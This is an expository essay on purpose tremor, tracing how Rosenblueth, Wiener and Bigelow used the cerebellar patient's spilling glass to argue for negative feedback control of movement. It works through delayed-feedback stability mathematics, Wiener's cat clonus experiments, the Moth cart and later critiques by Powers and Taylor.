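# Purpose tremor: Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's example of overcorrecting feedback

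## The patient, the glass of water and what the authors claimed

Purpose tremor is a shaking that appears when a person with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, tries to make a voluntary movement. Neurologists now call it intention tremor. In the 1940s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow used the condition to argue that people control their movements much as certain machines do, by measuring how far they are from a goal and correcting for the difference. Their argument was part of the founding of cybernetics, Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

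In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) described a patient who looks healthy while sitting still. When the patient is asked to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the hand starts to swing back and forth, more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. They gave this test one paragraph and called it typical of cerebellar disease. They cited no case history and gave no figures for how fast or how far the hand swings.

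The patient spills the water because the muscles, though strong enough, no longer work together, a disorder that physicians call ataxia. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to explain it through negative feedback, in which a system measures its remaining error and uses that measurement to reduce the error. A household thermostat, for example, turns the heating up when the room is colder than the setting and down when it is warmer. The feedback is called "negative" because the correction always opposes the departure from the setting. The three men set aside a broader sense of the word feedback, which engineers also used for any arrangement that returns part of a machine's output to its input. In some electrical amplifiers, for instance, the returned signal may add to the original one and correct nothing.

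A person moving an arm has to measure the error with their senses. Some of the information comes from sight, and much of the rest comes from proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving. Proprioception relies on receptors in the joints, tendons and muscles, and it lets a person touch their nose with their eyes shut.

### How the example arose

Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, traced the idea to the Second World War. Najafi and Galison (2003) recount in *The Ontology of the Enemy* that in September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to volunteer his services. He and Bigelow later worked on an anti-aircraft predictor. Aeroplanes of that period flew at an appreciable fraction of a shell's speed, so a gunner had to aim where the plane would be when the shell arrived. The predictor was to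 calculate that position from the plane's past track.

A pilot flew the target, and in most installations a human gun-pointer was part of the aiming system. Wiener and Bigelow therefore wanted to describe human steering in the same mathematics as the machinery. They concluded that feedback was an extremely important factor in voluntary activity.

Wiener's mechanical example was a ship's steering engine. The engine turns the rudder until its angle matches the wheel's, and the difference between the two angles controls the steam valves. If friction slows the rudder, the difference lasts longer, more steam enters to push the rudder the right way, and it still reaches the intended angle. The ship therefore steers in much the same way under light and heavy loads. But under certain conditions of delay, too abrupt a correction carries the rudder past the intended angle, the return correction carries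 it even further past on the other side, and the mechanism starts to swing wildly, which engineers call hunting.

If a person picking up a pencil relies on a loop of this kind, the loop should be able to fail in the same way. To find out whether it does, Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth, then at Harvard Medical School, whom Wiener knew from a monthly dinner meeting on scientific method. They wanted to know whether there was any disorder in which a patient attempting a voluntary act, such as picking up a pencil, overshoots and goes into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was a well-known one called purpose tremor, often associated with injury to the cerebellum. Wiener called this "a most significant confirmation" of their hypothesis about at least some voluntary activity.

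Wiener, one of the participants, published this recollection five years after the joint paper, which mentions neither the predictor nor the question to Rosenblueth. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering also traces the paper to the predictor, a project that did not succeed. But later histories rely heavily on Wiener's account, so their agreement with it adds little evidence.

If the conversation went as Wiener remembered, it is some evidence that faulty feedback explains the tremor, since he and Bigelow had worked out this kind of breakdown before they knew that physicians had seen it. It is not strong evidence, because they asked whether any disorder fitted the description, and a hand can shake for many reasons. Rosenblueth's answer established that a disorder with the right outward appearance existed, but it did not establish the cause.

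### The example in the 1943 paper

The joint paper came out in a philosophy journal, and the patient is a small part of it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted to classify behaviour and to rehabilitate the concept of purpose, which had lost credibility among scientists. They considered what an object does to its surroundings and what the surroundings do to it, and ignored its internal construction. On that basis they divided behaviour in successive steps.

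Behaviour is active when the object itself supplies the energy for it, which a thrown object does not. Active behaviour is purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully, but a roulette wheel is designed to have no goal, and a clock's movement tends towards no final state. Purposeful behaviour involves feedback when signals from the goal modify it along the way. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but involves no feedback, because it is over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. Feedback behaviour may also be predictive. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source that attracts it.

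Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reserved the old philosophical word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Critics disputed this definition of purpose, and Rosenblueth and Wiener were still defending it in 1950, using the example of a car that follows a man in order to run him down. *The Engineering of Purpose* opens with that passage.

Carrying a glass to the mouth is active and purposeful, and the authors treated it as feedback behaviour. They did not say whether it is also predictive. They introduced the patient while explaining a drawback of continuous feedback, just before discussing prediction.

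The glass of water appears twice in the paper, first in the hand of a healthy person. The authors pointed out that someone who decides to take a glass and bring it to the mouth does not order particular muscles to contract by particular amounts in a particular sequence. People "merely trip the purpose and the reaction follows automatically". The authors offered this as a reason why physiologists had explained so little about voluntary movement, because an experimenter who stimulates the motor regions of the cortex sets off the output pathways but not a purpose.

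Before returning to the glass of water, this time in a patient's hand, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described an imaginary machine that steers towards a moving light. The direction and intensity of the light control its path. If the machine swings well past the light while following it, the light acts on it more strongly and turns it back the other way. If it overshoots again, the swings grow and the machine misses its target. They attributed this to inadequate damping, where damping is whatever makes an oscillation die away. Without enough damping, they wrote, feedback that is negative in general becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation, so it amplifies the swing it should suppress.

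Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow rightly found the machine's likeness to the cerebellar patient striking. In both cases the goal is definite, the corrections alternate in direction and the swings widen until the act fails. But the machine follows a moving light, while the patient's mouth stays roughly still. The light is also an obvious source of information for the machine, and they named no equivalent for the patient. They wrote of signals from the goal, yet nobody can see their own mouth without a mirror, so the patient must use some other sense to judge how near the glass is. Proprioception is the natural candidate, but the 1943 paper does not mention it. The paper also does not use the phrase "purpose tremor".

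Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow found the analogy between the patient and a badly damped machine so vivid that they ventured to suggest that the main function of the cerebellum was to control the feedback mechanisms in purposeful movement. That is a large inference for a paper whose declared method ignores internal construction. They also held that organisms and machines may behave alike while differing deeply in structure. By that reasoning, the patient and the machine could swing in the same way for different internal reasons.

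### The pencil, the cigarette and the second patient

Wiener returned to the subject in several places in *Cybernetics*. His example in the introduction is picking up a pencil. Once a person wills to do this, the movement proceeds so that the amount by which the pencil is not yet picked up decreases at each stage. The nervous system must therefore receive a continual report of that amount. Wiener wrote that the report may come partly through the eyes but is more generally proprioceptive, a channel the 1943 paper had not mentioned.

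The fourth chapter opens with two patients in a neurological clinic. One can move his legs on request, but he walks uncertainly, looking at the ground and kicking each leg forward. He has tabes dorsalis, a late result of syphilis that damages the part of the spinal cord that receives sensation. He has little or no sense of where his legs are, so he relies on his eyes and the balance organs of his inner ear. When he is blindfolded, his inner ear alone is not enough to keep him standing.

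The other patient has a cerebellar injury. When offered a cigarette, he swings his hand past it, back past it, and past it again, until the movement is only a violent oscillation. When given a glass of water, he spills it all before it reaches his mouth. According to Wiener, he has lost none of his proprioceptive sense.

Comparing the two patients makes the argument more exact. Both men have ataxia and sound muscles. The patient with tabes dorsalis gets too little information back from his limbs, while the cerebellar patient, on Wiener's account, gets the information intact but his nervous system responds to it by the wrong amount. Having feedback is therefore not enough to prevent ataxia. Wiener remarked that a badly designed thermostat can make the temperature of a house swing in a way similar to the cerebellar patient's movements.

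Wiener's descriptions of the tremor do not quite match one another. In 1943 the oscillation grows as the glass approaches the mouth. The cigarette patient swings back and forth across the target itself, and Wiener did not say that the swings widened. Later in the same chapter the patient upsets the glass in trying to pick it up. The diagnosis also changes a little. In the introduction Wiener attributes the tremor to excessive feedback, which suggests corrections that are too strong. In the fourth chapter he attributes it to disturbed proportioning, which could cover corrections that are either too strong or too weak. These passages do not establish whether the swings really grow, or around what point. They are sketches of a clinical type, and Wiener gave no measurements.

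Wiener also distinguished purpose tremor, which appears only when a cerebellar patient attempts a task, from the tremor of Parkinson's disease, which is most typical at rest and often eases during a definite task. Some surgeons with Parkinson's operate quite efficiently. He explained the difference by describing two kinds of feedback. Voluntary feedback reduces the distance to the goal. Postural feedback maintains the general tension of the muscles, and an arm needs it because a single loop cannot in general keep a system with so many joints steady. He assigned purpose tremor to the voluntary loop and Parkinsonism to the postural ones because purpose tremor occurs only during an attempted task. That timing is equally consistent with some other mechanism that is active only during movement.

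### Three claims in one example

The glass of water carries three separate claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

The broadest claim is that the remaining error guides voluntary action, so that the hand gets to the glass because the nervous system keeps registering how far it still has to go. Even in 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow made an exception for movements as fast as a snake's strike, and in 1948 Wiener spoke of "at least some" voluntary activity. Measurement is needed to determine how much of an ordinary human reach is slow enough to be corrected on the way.

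Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow also claimed that the tremor occurs because the feedback loop guiding the arm becomes unstable. People might well guide their movements by the remaining error and still shake for another reason, such as a group of nerve cells firing rhythmically on its own and driving the arm. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter would have to change the load on the arm or the information that comes back from it, and see whether the tremor changed too.

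The resemblance between patient and machine gives the least support to the claim that the cerebellum regulates the loop. A ship's steering engine may begin to hunt because a linkage has worn slack, but that does not show that the linkage's main function is to prevent hunting. Similarly, damage to the cerebellum could disrupt control of the arm even if regulation is not the cerebellum's main function.

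Wiener seems to have grown more careful on this point. In 1943 he and his coauthors wrote of the "main function" of the cerebellum, but by 1948 he wrote that it probably had "some function of proportioning" the muscular response to the proprioceptive input, and that disturbing this function could result in a tremor, among other things. The later wording claims less about the cerebellum as a whole, but it is more specific, because it says that the cerebellum helps set how large a response a given proprioceptive signal produces. Engineers call this the gain of the loop, the strength of the correction for an error of a given size. Neurologists called a related fault dysmetria, or abnormal measurement, and *Physiological basis of cerebellar dysmetria* (1975) treats the tremor that accompanies movement as one of its consequences.

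## Why a correcting loop can overshoot and keep swinging

A negative feedback loop that responds strongly to old information can drive a hand past a glass, even though every correction is aimed at the glass. The simple arithmetic that follows shows how, using illustrative figures rather than measurements of a patient.

### A hand ten centimetres from the glass

Suppose a person's hand is 10 cm from a glass, and at each step the nervous system corrects the hand's position by g times the error, where g is the gain. If the information about the error is up to date, each new error is (1 − g) times the last one. A gain of 1 brings the hand to the glass in a single step. A gain of 1.2 takes it 2 cm too far, then leaves it 0.4 cm short, and the error soon becomes negligible. The errors shrink for any gain between 0 and 2, so a correction that is somewhat too strong does little harm.

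Now suppose the information is one step old. Each correction then depends on where the hand was one step earlier:

e(n+1) = e(n) − g·e(n−1)

The hand has been resting 10 cm from the glass, so the first two errors are both 10. A minus sign means the hand has gone past the glass.

| Gain g | Successive errors in cm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10, 10, 8, 6, 4.4, 3.2, 2.3, 1.7 | slow approach, no overshoot |
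| 0.8 | 10, 10, 2, −6, −7.6, −2.8, 3.3, 5.5 | swings that die away |
| 1.0 | 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 | the same swing for ever |
| 1.2 | 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1, 12.9 | swings that grow |

With a gain of 1.2, the first correction moves the hand 12 cm and leaves it 2 cm past the glass. The second correction still responds to the original error of 10 cm, so instead of bringing the hand back, it pushes it another 12 cm the same way. The hand is now 14 cm past the glass, further away than when it started.

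We can find the limit by looking for errors that are multiplied by the same factor r at every step. The rule then gives r² − r + g = 0, so r = (1 ± √(1 − 4g))/2. For gains up to 1/4, both values of r lie between 0 and 1, and the hand approaches the glass without passing it. Above 1/4, 1 − 4g is negative, so the two values of r are complex and the hand swings from one side of the glass to the other. The two values are equal in size and their product is g, so each has size √g. The swing therefore shrinks if g is below 1 and grows if g is above 1, which means that one step of delay has lowered the safe limit on the gain from 2 to 1.

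### The smooth version

An arm moves smoothly, so a differential equation describes it better than a series of steps:

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

Here x is the distance still to go, τ is the delay, and k is the gain, now defined as the speed of the correction per centimetre of error. *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions* (Wang, 2014) derives the equation's two limits with elementary mathematics.

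Overshooting begins at the lower limit. If the hand approaches without overshooting, its distance should eventually shrink like e^(−at) for some rate a. Substituting this into the equation gives kτ = aτ·e^(−aτ). The right-hand side is at most 1/e, about 0.37, which it reaches when aτ = 1. If kτ is larger than this, no rate a satisfies the equation, so the hand must overshoot.

At the upper limit the swing neither grows nor shrinks. Suppose x = cos ωt. The left side of the equation is then −ω sin ωt and the right side is −k cos(ωt − ωτ). They are equal at all times if ωτ = π/2 and k = ω, so the limit is kτ = π/2, about 1.57. The period, 2π/ω, is then 4τ. Between the two limits the swings die away, as *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) sets out, and above π/2 they grow.

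For a delay of 0.1 seconds, the hand begins to overshoot when k exceeds 3.7 per second, and the swings grow when k exceeds 15.7 per second. At that upper limit the hand swings 2.5 times a second, so each cycle lasts four times the delay. The same is true of the stepwise example at g = 1. Its information is one step old when a correction starts, and the middle of the correction comes half a step later, so the delay is one and a half steps and the cycle lasts six steps.

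### When a correction pushes the wrong way

Poorly damped feedback turns positive at certain frequencies because its corrections arrive late, an explanation Rosenblueth and colleagues did not give. Suppose a hand is swinging from side to side and each correction takes effect half a cycle late. A push to the left, meant for a hand that was too far right, arrives when the hand is too far left and sends it further. The same delay hardly matters during a slow drift, because the hand is still on the same side when the correction arrives. The same loop can therefore give negative feedback for slow changes and positive feedback for a faster swing.

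In the smooth version, the delay supplies only a quarter of a cycle. The correction sets the hand's velocity, and in a regular swing position lags velocity by another quarter. The hand gets its strongest push onward as it passes over the glass, because the correction is responding to the error one delay earlier, when the hand was at the end of its swing. Since that delay is a quarter of a cycle, the period at the limit is four delays rather than two.

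A swing grows only if the returning push is both badly timed and large enough. McCulloch and Pitts, in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, compared the size of a disturbance after it has gone round the loop with its original size. If the ratio is one at some frequency, the disturbance keeps oscillating, and if it is greater, the oscillation grows. They wrote that feedback regulates only while this ratio is below one, which is too strict as a general rule. In an ordinary loop, the ratio may be far above one for slow changes, provided it has fallen below one at the frequency where the correction reverses.

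### Wiener's test

Wiener gave a general test for this in *Cybernetics*, a version of the Nyquist criterion. He used A for what the motor or muscle does to its input. The feedback path multiplies the output by a number λ and subtracts the result from the original input X. The output is then X·A/(1 + λA), which becomes infinite when A = −1/λ.

A depends on the frequency at which the input swings. For each frequency, one can plot A as a point. Its distance from the centre gives the size of the output relative to the input, and its direction gives how late the output is. A point on the negative horizontal axis means the output is half a cycle late. The points for all frequencies form a curve. If −1/λ lies inside the region the curve encloses, the system's oscillations grow. If −1/λ lies outside, the system is stable. If it lies on the curve, the system will usually oscillate at a constant size.

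For a pure delay, the output matches the input in size at every frequency but arrives later, so the curve is a circle of radius 1. The point −1/λ falls inside it when λ exceeds 1. With λ = 1.2, each trip round the loop reverses a deviation and enlarges it by a fifth. The smoothly moving hand has a different limit because its corrections add up over time. For the hand, A is half a cycle late when ω = π/(2τ), and its size there is k/ω, or 2kτ/π. With λ = 1, that size exceeds 1 when kτ exceeds π/2, so Wiener's test agrees with the earlier result.

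Many physical parts respond gradually, as a thermometer does in hot water, rather than all at once after a fixed delay. Such a part, with response time T, delays a swing of frequency ω by an angle whose tangent is ωT and shrinks it to 1/√(1 + ω²T²) of its size. The angle is always less than 90 degrees, a quarter of a cycle, so two such lags in a row total less than half a cycle. Wiener found that with one lag or two equal ones, any amount of feedback is stable.

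Three equal lags reach half a cycle when each contributes 60 degrees. This happens at ωT = √3, where each lag halves the swing, so together they reduce it to an eighth. The curve therefore crosses the negative axis at −1/8, and −1/λ falls inside the curve when λ exceeds the limit of 8.

The 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* wrongly gives the multiplier's limit as 1/8. Wiener's equation for the curve shows that it crosses the axis at a distance of 1/8, and the limit is the reciprocal of that distance, 8. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability*, a textbook chapter on feedback, also gives 8. In its worked cases, disturbances die away at a gain of 1, produce a constant swing at 8, and produce a growing swing at 64. The crossing point also determines the frequency at which oscillation begins, which Wiener's group calculated for a cat's muscle.

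### Why the swings stop growing

In these equations, the swing grows forever when the gain is above the limit. A real arm's swing can't, because muscles have a maximum force and speed. Suppose the hand with a gain of 1.2 and old information can move at most 8 cm per step. Its errors in centimetres then run 10, 10, 2, −6, −8.4, −1.2, 6.8, 8.2, and soon settle into a repeating cycle of 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0. Large errors now get corrections that are small for their size, so the effective gain falls as the swing grows, until the swing stays the same size.

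Wiener thought some physiological tremors might work roughly like this. He imagined an amplifier in the loop whose gain falls as its average input rises, so that the tremor settles at a definite size and frequency.

Plant roots are a slower example. In *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots*, Noronha, Kaneko and Fujimoto (2026) modelled the wavy root growth of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories. The roots sense gravity and bend back towards the vertical after a delay of about two hours. The model uses the delayed equation, with a correction proportional to the sine of the root's tilt. Just above kτ = π/2, the modelled root settled into a steady oscillation with a period of about four times the delay. Three other response curves that rise less steeply or even fall at large tilts gave the same period, but the size of the swing varied.

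An unstable loop can produce a steady tremor as well as the widening swings that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described. In models of such loops, the delay largely sets the frequency of the tremor, while a higher gain mainly makes the swings larger. So if cerebellar damage lengthened the delay, the tremor should be slower, whereas a higher gain alone should leave its frequency much the same. A real arm's weight and slow muscles add further lags, so an experimenter could not find the nerve delay by dividing the tremor's period by four.

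### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to lower the gain, but a weaker correction is slower. In the stepwise example, the hand with a gain of 0.2 is still 1.7 cm from the glass after six corrections. A weaker correction also offsets less of a steady disturbance, such as a load. A loop with multiplier λ leaves 1/(1 + λ) of the disturbance's effect uncorrected. With three equal lags, λ must stay below 8, so more than a ninth of the effect always remains.

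Damping allows a higher gain. It adds a term, −μx, to the delayed equation, so part of the deviation dies away before the delayed correction arrives. *The strong unstable manifold and periodic solutions in differential delay equations* (2024) proves that this raises the limit on k above π/(2τ). With a delay of 0.1 seconds and μ = 10 per second, the limit rises from 15.7 to 22.6 per second.

Adding a second, inner loop can stabilise a system that no adjustment of a single loop would stabilise. Wiener took his example from a book by MacColl on the automatic steering of ships. A gyrocompass measures how far the ship is off course, and the steering engine turns the rudder at a speed proportional to that error. Suppose the ship is pointing too far left. The rudder keeps turning to the right while any error remains, so it reaches its greatest angle just as the ship comes onto course. It begins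 to return only after the ship has swung past. Wiener showed that no strength of feedback stabilises this arrangement, even with friction from the water.

The ship would steer well if the rudder's angle, instead of its turning speed, were proportional to the error. To achieve this, designers add an inner loop that compares the rudder's measured angle with the angle required by the course error. The steering engine then acts on the difference. The equations show that a stronger inner loop permits a stronger outer one, although some friction on the ship's turning is still necessary. Wiener drew on such cases when he argued that an arm needs postural feedback too. If he was right, a hand could begin to swing because a supporting loop had weakened, even if the voluntary loop's gain had not changed.

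Wiener also mentioned anticipation, as when a hunter aims ahead of a flying duck, which can make up for some of a delay.

### Powers's objection

The control theorist William Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argued that four blunders had kept cybernetics from transforming psychology. He blamed Wiener for one, a diagram whose "input" readers mistook for a sensory signal. Powers wrote that this input is the goal, which in an organism comes from inside. His complaint does not affect the stability limits.

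Powers made the objection about delay in a 1992 post preserved in CSGnet's *Devil's Bibliography*. Psychologists had told his colleagues that feedback is too slow for many kinds of behaviour. Powers called this "a myth tracing back to cybernetics" and said the psychiatrist Ross Ashby had done much to start it. He replied that feedback begins as soon as an action begins, so the supposed lag disappears. He also argued that the loops controlling limbs are much faster than a visual reaction, and that suitable filtering can stabilise a loop despite its delay.

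His first reply goes too far. In the equation for the smoothly moving hand, feedback acts at every moment, but the stability limit remains because the information is still just as old.

His figures for the delays matter more. He gave 9 or 10 milliseconds for the lowest spinal loops, about 50 for loops through the brainstem and 200 for a reaction to a sudden sight. The formulas give very different limits for these delays.

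| Delay | k where overshoot begins | k where swings grow | Frequency at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 36.8 per second | 157 per second | 25 Hz |
| 50 ms | 7.4 per second | 31.4 per second | 5 Hz |
| 200 ms | 1.8 per second | 7.9 per second | 1.25 Hz |

A spinal loop can thus correct twenty times as strongly as a visual one before it becomes unstable. Powers was right that visual reaction time is a poor guide to what feedback in general can do.

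For the filtering, Powers referred readers to his 1978 article. There he treated behaviour as a series of steps and at first found that a loop was stable only if its gain was below 1, the same limit Wiener gave for a pure delay. Yet people using a stick to hold a bar of light steady on a screen against slow disturbances typically showed loop gains of at least 30. Powers resolved the conflict with a slowing factor K, which lets the output move only a fraction of the way to its newly calculated value at each step. For a loop gain of 30, the best K is 1/31, and the system settles in one step. At 2/31 it oscillates endlessly. The calculation is the same as in the earlier example of the hand with fresh information, with g = 31K.

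The result depends on the information being fresh at each step. If it is one step older, the limit on K falls from 2/31 to 1/30. At 1/31, previously the best setting, the system now swings back and forth, and the swings shrink by less than 2 per cent per step. The smooth equation also doesn't support Powers's claim that a well-filtered loop can settle within one reaction time. At the point where overshoot begins, the error shrinks at a rate of 1/τ, so it takes several times the delay to become small. Other filters may do better, but they have to suit the delay. Powers himself wrote in 1978 that stability requires a trade-off between loop gain and speed of response.

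Powers was therefore right that delay does not make feedback inherently unstable, and healthy people keep their hands steady despite it. Wiener had not claimed otherwise; he found that some systems stay stable under any amount of feedback, and that others stay stable if the feedback is below a certain limit. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called continuous feedback more effective than acting without it, especially when the goal is moving. They made an exception only for very fast movements, such as a snake's strike.

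## Wiener's tests on a cat muscle and a light-seeking cart

The equations for an unstable loop predict how fast it will swing, so experimenters can test them on a living loop if they can measure its parts. Wiener and Rosenblueth tried this in Mexico in the summer of 1946. Rosenblueth had moved there in 1944 to head the physiology department of the new National Institute of Cardiology, as Masani (1990) relates in *Arturo Rosenblueth and Wiener's Work in Physiology*. They began with clonus, the repeated contraction of a loaded muscle after a single tap, which is a simpler rhythm than the tremor of a reaching arm.

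### Clonus in a cat's thigh

They worked on the quadriceps, the muscle that straightens the knee. Stretching the muscle excites receptors inside it, which send signals along a sensory nerve to the spinal cord. A motor nerve then carries impulses back, and the muscle contracts. Because the contraction opposes the stretch, this is a negative feedback loop, a short one with only two nerve cells in the chain.

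Wiener described the procedure in *Cybernetics*. He and Rosenblueth cut the muscle's attachment and fixed it to a lever under a known tension. In some recordings they held the muscle's length constant, and in others its load. An oscillograph simultaneously recorded the muscle's electrical activity. They first decerebrated the cats under ether, to remove the influence of the higher parts of the brain, and later cut the spinal cord at chest level. In many cases they gave strychnine to strengthen the reflexes. They then loaded the muscle until a tap would start the clonus, and noted its frequency, its size and the tension around which it swung.

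To predict the frequency, they measured how single impulses passed through the parts of the loop and applied the methods engineers use to analyze hunting in machines. The calculation gave 13.9 contractions per second. At that rate a cycle lasts 72 milliseconds, so the nerves, synapse and muscle would together have to delay the signal by half a cycle, about 36 milliseconds.

The engineers' methods assume a linear loop, in which doubling the input to any part doubles its output. When such a loop oscillates steadily, it traces a smooth sine wave. The firing of the motor nerve did not trace a sine wave, but its logarithm came much closer. Wiener explained this by the way nerve cells combine signals. A cell in the spinal cord fires only if enough impulses reach it within a short time, so under suitable conditions the probabilities of those impulses multiply instead of adding. Partial inhibition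 likewise multiplies the response by a small number. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the loop is roughly linear on a logarithmic scale. The approximation fails when inhibition is complete, because that multiplies the response by zero, which has no logarithm.

The clonus they observed ranged from 7 to 30 contractions per second, but was generally between about 12 and 17. Wiener called the agreement with the predicted rate excellent. It is good evidence in one respect, because the calculation used data from single impulses rather than from the rhythm it was meant to predict. However, the choice of a logarithmic scale rested partly on the shape of the clonus itself, and a single predicted rate cannot explain a fourfold spread in the observed rates.

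Changing the load altered the frequency much less than they had expected, and they concluded that the properties of the nerve and muscle loop mainly set the frequency. This counts against a purely mechanical vibration, since a weight on a spring oscillates at half the frequency when it is four times as heavy. The result is also consistent with a group of cells in the spinal cord that fires rhythmically on its own, since its frequency would stay the same under different loads. Cutting the sensory nerve would help to separate these explanations, because a reflex loop cannot oscillate once it is open. Wiener's account mentions no such cut, so the case for the loop rests mainly on the match between 13.9 and the usual range.

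The experiments therefore support the idea that engineers' methods can describe a spinal reflex that has begun to oscillate. They did not test the cerebellum or voluntary reaching. In the cats with severed spinal cords, the cerebellum could not have been part of the nerve loop that moved the thigh, and the muscle was pulling a lever, not reaching for an object. The reflex also resembles Wiener's postural feedback more than his voluntary feedback.

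Wiener saw a possible connection with the brain. The size of the clonus and the underlying tension both changed slowly, and he suspected that longer chains of nerve cells, reaching well above the spinal loop, adjusted the loop's gain. If so, brain damage might make a spinal loop unstable without changing its timing. Wiener did not extend this conjecture about clonus to the patient with the glass of water.

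Wiener and Rosenblueth presented the results at two meetings in the autumn of 1946, but they thought the work too hurried to publish. They were repeating it in 1947, and Wiener wrote that the confirmation they were seeking "might amount to a refutation". The 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* still cites the articles on clonus as unpublished, and the *Bibliography of Norbert Wiener* lists none of them among his works up to 1962. The study was published in 1985, 21 years after Wiener's death, with J. García Ramos as a third author. Until then, readers of *Cybernetics* had only about two pages on the work, which give neither the number of cats nor the delays used in the calculation.

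### The Moth and the Bedbug

The other test was a machine, which Wiener (1950) described in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He wanted a working model of both kinds of feedback, voluntary and postural, and of the tremor he associated with each. He discussed the idea with Jerome Wiesner of the electronics laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Henry Singleton built the machine.

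The result was a small three-wheeled cart with a motor on the rear axle and a front wheel steered by a tiller. Two photocells faced forward, one covering the left side and the other the right. A circuit compared them and produced a signal whose direction depended on which side was brighter. This signal passed through an adjustable amplifier to a small motor, which set a target position for the tiller. Another motor turned the tiller. These two motors each moved one contact of a potentiometer, which measured the gap between the tiller and its target position. Another adjustable amplifier strengthened that measurement and sent it to the tiller's motor, which closed the gap.

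The cart steers towards the light when its circuit is connected one way, and its builders called it the Moth. Reversing the connection makes it steer away, and they called this version the Bedbug. The cart has an outer feedback loop through the light and an inner one through the tiller alone, much like the ship with an extra loop around its rudder.

| | Steering loop | Positioning loop |
|---|---|---|
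| Error | one side is brighter than the other | the tiller is away from its target position |
| Correction | turns the cart | turns the tiller |
| Effect of too much gain | the cart swings ever more widely as it seeks or avoids the light | the rudder shakes when there is no light |
| Wiener's human counterpart | voluntary feedback and purpose tremor | postural feedback and Parkinsonian tremor |

The cart reproduces Wiener's contrast between a tremor that appears during a task and one that eases during it, with light providing the task. Wiener wrote that both tremors come from excessive feedback, and that voluntary feedback opposes postural feedback in the parts that the postural loop controls. Having a purpose therefore reduces the postural loop's effective gain, perhaps by enough to stop the shaking.

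Wiener wrote that this could be shown mathematically, but the book gives no calculation, and the explanation is not obvious. In a linear loop, a steady command does not change the stability limit, so giving the tiller a new target position would leave it shaking. Light could steady the tiller if the rudder's shaking turned the cart slightly and the photocells then returned a signal that opposed the shaking at the right moment. It could also do so if some part of the loop responded less strongly to small changes when a large signal was already driving it. Wiener did not say which mechanism was at work in the cart or in a patient.

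The cart shows that two loops are enough to produce both patterns, which an argument on paper had not done. But its builders built in the loops and could turn up either amplifier. In a patient, there needs to be evidence that the loops exist and that their gain is too high. Even if a faulty loop does cause purpose tremor, a longer delay or weaker damping could make the loop unstable without any increase in gain.

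Geometry is another reason for caution, because the cart's swings may widen near a lamp even if nobody touches the amplifier. If the cart is on a straight path that will pass 10 cm to one side of the lamp, the lamp lies about 6 degrees off the cart's heading when it is a metre ahead and about 27 degrees off when it is 20 cm ahead. The same sideways error can therefore produce a much larger steering correction as the cart gets closer. The patient's hand also swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, but nothing suggests that the nervous system measures the remaining distance as an angle.

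Physiologists also attribute shaking to causes other than overcorrecting feedback. *Tremor and Clonus*, a reference chapter, divides the mechanisms into three kinds: mechanical, in which a limb vibrates like a weight on a spring; reflex, in which a reflex repeatedly overcorrects; and central, in which nerve cells in the brain generate a rhythm. All three can make a hand move back and forth, so one could not identify the cause from a photograph of the movement.

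The United States Army Medical Corps took photographs of the Moth to compare with photographs of patients and to help teach army neurologists. The resemblance is useful for teaching whatever its cause. Wiener acknowledged that the machine might look at first like an exercise in virtuosity. He was less cautious about the anatomy than he had been in 1948, and called the cerebellum the central control station of the mechanism that breaks down in purpose tremor. The cart could not support that change, because no part of it represents the cerebellum.

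### Whether a failing cart has a purpose

The Moth may never reach the lamp when its gain is turned up, but it still seems to fit the 1943 definition of purposeful behaviour, which requires only that an observer may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow contrasted this with the behaviour of a machine set to strike a luminous object without receiving any signals from it on the way. If someone moves the object, that machine misses without changing its path, whereas the Moth keeps making corrections that depend on the light even as it misses. How the Moth misses is therefore evidence of how it steers, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow interpreted the patient's tremor in the same way.

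Purpose has a small place in Wiener's later book, *Cybernetics*. *The Things We Do* points out that the book's index lists the word only as part of "purpose tremor", and criticizes the early theory for not making clear how a feedback system represents a purpose or where the purpose comes from. The cart's purpose clearly comes from its wiring, since reversing one connection makes it avoid light instead of seeking it.

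In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 paper's definitions were too loose. The paper counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so, Taylor noted, a perfectly still object behaves if other things move around it. He also noted that the paper's definition of a goal relies on the word "correlation" without defining it, though in ordinary use the word can mean almost any mutual relation. A failing cart that ends up against the wall also stands in a definite relation to the lamp, so something besides its final position has to make the lamp its goal and the wall a failure.

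Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could answer that the error relative to the lamp controls the cart, which is how they defined negative feedback. Taylor suggested that the same idea could be expressed by saying that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. He referred to *Cybernetics*, where Wiener had described feedback in similar terms. But the two descriptions are not equivalent, because friction also opposes whatever a sliding box is doing, even though the box has no goal.

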